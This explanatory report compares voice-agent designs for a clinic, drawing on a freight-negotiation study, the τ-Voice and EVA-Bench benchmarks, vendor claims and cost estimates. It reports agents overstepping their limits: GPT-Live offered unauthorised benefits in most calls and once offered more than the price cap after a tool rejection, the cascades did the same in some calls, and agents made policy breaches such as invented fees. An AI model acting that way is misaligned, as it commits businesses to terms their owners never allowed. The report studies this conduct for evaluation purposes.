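Popoca Moran and colleagues work for a freight company that wanted an agent to negotiate prices with truckers by phone. They compared GPT-Live with two cascades, one running on Pipecat and the other on LiveKit. All three systems faced the same caller, a program that used fixed rules to choose which of 47 recorded Spanish lines to play. The comparison covers 77 calls per system, with telephone-quality audio but not over the telephone network.

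At the median, GPT-Live answered 171 milliseconds sooner than Pipecat, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 milliseconds slower to 323 faster. With each recorded line weighted equally, the two were almost equally fast. Without a tool call, Pipecat was faster, at 1.8 seconds compared with 2.1 for GPT-Live. A tool call added about a second in every system, more than any difference between the systems. GPT-Live made its first sound almost half a second before Pipecat, but that sound was often a filler such as "let me check".

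Checking each sentence for about 100 milliseconds would lengthen Pipecat's median wait by 4%. Holding audio in two-second segments for checking would nearly double GPT-Live's wait.

The systems differed more in how accurately they understood callers. The cascades got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong and GPT-Live 3%, although all three systems had low overall word error rates. In one line, the caller said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." Among the replies that showed which figure the agent had understood, 11 of the cascades' 12 used the old figure, while all seven of GPT-Live's used the new one. Both cascades used the same speech recognizer, Deepgram's nova-3, which usually dropped the "five hundred", so another recognizer might do better.

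A patient who says "ten, no, ten thirty" could end up with an appointment at ten for the same reason. A topic check wouldn't detect the mistake, because "I've booked you for ten" breaks no rule. The clinic should have the agent read the time back and wait for a yes before booking.

An agent also has to distinguish a yes from an "ok" that only shows the caller is listening. In a separate set of 15 calls per system, the program said things like "ok" and "uh-huh", known as backchannels, while the agent was talking. With default settings, the cascades almost always stopped speaking, and sometimes took the sound as an answer. Pipecat's agent registered a deal right after an "ok" in three calls, LiveKit's in two and GPT-Live's in none. In one of the Pipecat calls, the log contained the agent's full request for agreement followed by the caller's "ok", although the caller had heard only the start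 of the offer. Pipecat and LiveKit have settings that might prevent this, but the researchers didn't test them.

GPT-Live did worse at staying within its authority. Besides money, the agents could offer truckers only benefits from an authorized list, and a tool was supposed to record each offer and supply its wording. In 61 of its 77 calls, GPT-Live offered at least one benefit that the tool had not recorded. Pipecat's agent did this in 16 calls and LiveKit's in 20. GPT-Live also once offered 24,000 pesos, above the 21,000 limit, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried.

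Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a business's rule against unauthorized promises. The counts are descriptive. The voice model also received the same single prompt as the cascades instead of the divided prompt that OpenAI recommends, so a better setup might narrow the gap. The cascades made unrecorded offers too. They produced text first, but the test had no separate check on that text before it went to the synthesizer.

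### Finishing the task

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice agents could complete 278 customer-service tasks for simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In March 2026, speech-to-speech models from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

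Those voice scores are out of date. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *𝜏-voice* that an xAI model released in April scored 67%. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* gives the same model 52.1% in a run by Artificial Analysis. The 15-point difference between the runs is a good reason to compare models only within one tester's results.

By December 2026, the best model on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard solved 82.8% of the tasks in τ-Voice 2.0, the current version. The preference score in the table comes from people who complete the same task with two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The score works like a chess rating, so a higher number means more wins.

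| Model | Tasks solved | Time to first audio | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8% | 0.80 s | 1,051 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 75.0% | 0.39 s | 949 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra backend | 74.5% | 1.34 s | 984 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 0.81 s | 1,062 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol backend | 59.3% | 1.24 s | 1,001 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 0.81 s | 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 26.2% | 0.96 s | 1,078 |

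Most of the rise since March seems to come from better models rather than an easier test, because GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 35% under realistic conditions then and 38.8% on the newer version of the test. GPT-Live's results aren't strictly comparable with the others because it ran with a different simulated caller and extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its backend. Its two rows can be compared with each other, and they differ by 15 points with the same voice model, so much of its success depends on the text model behind it.

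People's preferences are a poor guide to competence. The model with the highest preference score in the table solved the fewest tasks. The scores also change as new models join the leaderboard. Its Chinese edition, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, listed GPT-Live with the Astra backend at 1,027 in November.

τ-Voice can't yet settle the choice between designs, because Sierra hasn't published a comparison with cascades. The preference test did include one in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave ElevenLabs' default cascade a score of 937, compared with 1,046 for the leading speech-to-speech model. On the usual chess scale, people would prefer the leader about 65% of the time. That cascade used GPT-4o Mini, an old and small language model, so a newer one might have done better.

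### Following written policies

τ-Voice counts a task as solved mainly when the company's records end up correct and the customer has received the necessary information, so an agent can pass while breaking a topic rule. For example, an agent that moved a caller's appointment to Thursday could pass even if it also told her that two ibuprofen should be fine, in breach of a rule against medical advice.

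EVA-Bench comes closer because it also scores what the agent says during the call. Bogavelli and colleagues ran 213 simulated calls five times each on 12 systems. The calls were to an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel department and an IT help desk. A language model scored faithfulness (whether the agent kept to its instructions, policies and tool results), and an audio model scored speech fidelity (whether the agent's speech was accurate). These two scores and the turn-taking score run from 0 to 1.

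| Design | Systems | Faithfulness | Speech fidelity | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 7 | 0.27–0.75 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Audio-native model that answers in text | 2 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.97 | 0.02–0.42 |
| Speech-to-speech model | 3 | 0.13–0.36 | 0.98–0.996 | 0.82–0.83 |

The most faithful system, a cascade built on GPT-5.4, scored 0.75 for faithfulness. A cascade with the same speech recognizer but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27, below the best speech-to-speech model. The choice of language model therefore matters at least as much as the choice between a cascade and a speech-to-speech model. The advantage of a cascade is that the clinic can choose a strong language model.

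Judges flagged policy violations in more conversations with speech-to-speech systems than with cascades, by an average of 24.6 percentage points. Bogavelli and colleagues caution that a system that breaks down early has fewer chances to violate a policy, and many of the cascades failed to finish their calls. The scoring also favors cascades, because it compares a cascade's reply with the transcript its language model received, but a speech-to-speech model's reply with what the caller meant to say. If both mishear "Tuesday" as "Thursday", only the speech-to-speech model loses faithfulness points.

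The speech fidelity scores have a similar problem. For a cascade, the judge compares the audio with the text the model wrote. A speech-to-speech model has no such text, so the judge checks only whether it correctly speaks key details from the caller and the tools, such as confirmation codes and prices. A score of 0.996 therefore doesn't show how closely the model's own transcript matches its speech, and a clinic that uses the transcript to catch forbidden advice can't rely on that score.

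The results also show that a system can complete many tasks and still follow its rules poorly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed the most tasks of any system, 74%, but scored only 0.36 for faithfulness. The GPT-5.4 cascade completed 61% and scored 0.75. Faithfulness mostly covers errors such as invented fees and skipped confirmations. None of these benchmarks measures how often an agent discusses a subject its business has forbidden.

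Few systems were consistent. The GPT-5.4 cascade met the benchmark's accuracy standard in 50% of calls, but its estimated chance of doing so five times in a row on the same scenario averaged only 22%. A clinic checking that its agent refuses questions about ibuprofen should therefore ask the same question many times, because one refusal is weak evidence that the agent will refuse consistently.

Difficult audio also hurt cascades more than speech-to-speech models. When the simulated caller had a French accent and was in a noisy coffee shop, task completion fell by an average of 19 points for cascades but by no more than about 5 for speech-to-speech models. Misheard names and codes probably explain much of the drop for cascades, because those that transcribed such details well also completed more tasks. Although the test used only one accented voice and one kind of noise, a clinic with many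 immigrant patients should try its recognizer on callers like them before choosing a cascade.

The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on turns that involved a tool. Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings and none of the usual time-saving techniques, so a well-tuned cascade could be faster. The audio-native models that answer in text showed no speed advantage, and one of them scored 0.02 for turn-taking. A clinic that chooses this design so the model can hear the caller's tone may not get faster replies.

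### Claims from companies with something to sell

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live for developers, it reported a 30-point improvement over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how models handle pauses, interruptions and backchannels. Artificial Analysis uses only part of that benchmark and found almost no difference. GPT-Live scored 94.9% or 97.3%, depending on the backend, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 92.7% or 95.7%, depending on the setting. Both results could be right, since the two testers may have chosen different cases, but the clinic shouldn't expect a 30-point improvement on its own calls.

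OpenAI also said in September that GPT-Live with the Astra backend ranked first on Tau3, a test of spoken customer-service tasks. In December, three models, including Phonic 1.1 and Gemini 4 Live, ranked ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's version of τ-Voice.

OpenAI's argument against separate turn detectors has better support. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains that the language model in OpenAI's older system couldn't start until the detector had detected the end of the caller's turn. Popoca Moran and colleagues found this problem in LiveKit's cascade, where the detector wrongly predicted in 31% of replies that the caller would continue, and waited 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6. Pipecat's detector, which waits for a shorter silence, ended the caller's turn in the middle of a line 513 times, although Pipecat joined the pieces before answering.

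Tony Stoyanov, chief technology officer of an OpenAI customer whose agent talks to patients, said that replacing a cascade with GPT-Live simplified the code base by 80% and removed 23,000 lines. This is believable, because a cascade needs code to connect its stages and handle interruptions. But OpenAI chose this testimonial, and Stoyanov doesn't say in it whether the agent's replies pass a check before patients hear them. If the clinic wanted to hold GPT-Live's audio until it passed a check, its supplier would have to write much of the removed code again, including a media relay, pause detection and fallbacks.

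*Best Realtime Voice Agent in 2026* says the advantage of a cascade is control, since a business can change the language model or the voice separately and can log the text for compliance. The article names ElevenLabs, which sells synthesis, and Deepgram, which sells recognition, as companies that still build on this approach. Both earn money when a business keeps the stages separate. ElevenLabs now also has speech-to-speech models on the leaderboard, so it can profit from either choice.

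The argument about changing parts is sound. Wu and colleagues replaced Sonnet with Haiku and lost almost nothing in role-keeping. They chose a cascade, the slower and more expensive design, because it followed instructions better. Their choice is more persuasive than a vendor's advice because their employer sells both Nova Sonic and the speech services in the cascade. The argument about logs is weaker, as the Pipecat call with the mistaken deal shows.

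### What a five-minute call costs

GPT-Live costs $0.05 a minute, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. OpenAI bills by the second and charges separately for the backend model and its tools.

The best available cost breakdown for the cascade is Wu and colleagues' estimate for ten turns: $0.02 for recognition, $0.19 for the language model and $0.18 for synthesis. To estimate the cost of GPT-Live's delegated replies, we can assume that the clinic's five-minute call also has ten replies and that GPT-Live delegates a third of them, the share of its replies that used a tool in the freight study. We can also assume that each delegated reply costs about $0.019, as much as one of Claude's in the cascade.

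The price of a check depends on the model that runs it. A check by a small model might cost a tenth as much as writing the reply, which would add $0.02 to the whole call. Using a model as expensive as the main one would add $0.19.

| | Cascade | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | $0.02 | Included in the voice price |
| Language model or backend | $0.19 | $0.06 |
| Synthesis or voice model | $0.18 | $0.25 |
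| **Total without a check** | **$0.39** | **$0.31** |
| With a cheap check on every reply | $0.41 | $0.33 |
| With an expensive check on every reply | $0.58 | $0.50 |

For the same money, the check can block a reply in the cascade but can only interrupt GPT-Live. To block GPT-Live's speech, the clinic would also have to pay for a relay and perhaps for re-transcription, which would add only a few cents at Transcribe's price in the example.

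GPT-Live would lose its eight-cent advantage if it delegated all ten replies, because the call would then cost $0.44 without a check, more than with the cascade. More frequent replies would increase its advantage. With 20 short replies in the same five minutes, GPT-Live's voice price would stay the same, while the cascade's language model would cost more than twice as much because it processes the whole growing conversation again before each reply.

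The $0.25 figure isn't typical of speech-to-speech models either. Wu and colleagues put a ten-turn session with Nova Sonic 2 at $0.05. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard lists Gemini 3.8 Live at $0.84 per hour of input audio and GPT-Realtime-1.5 at $11.44. These rates cover only input audio, so the clinic can't multiply them by the length of a call to get its full cost, but they show how widely prices vary among speech-to-speech models.

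False alarms may cost more than the check itself. If the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 10% of ten-reply calls will have at least one false alarm. If each of these calls goes to a nurse who earns $45 an hour and spends two minutes on it, each transfer costs $1.50. Averaged over all calls, that is about $0.14 per call, seven times the price of the cheap check. Halving the false alarms would therefore save the clinic more than getting the check for free.
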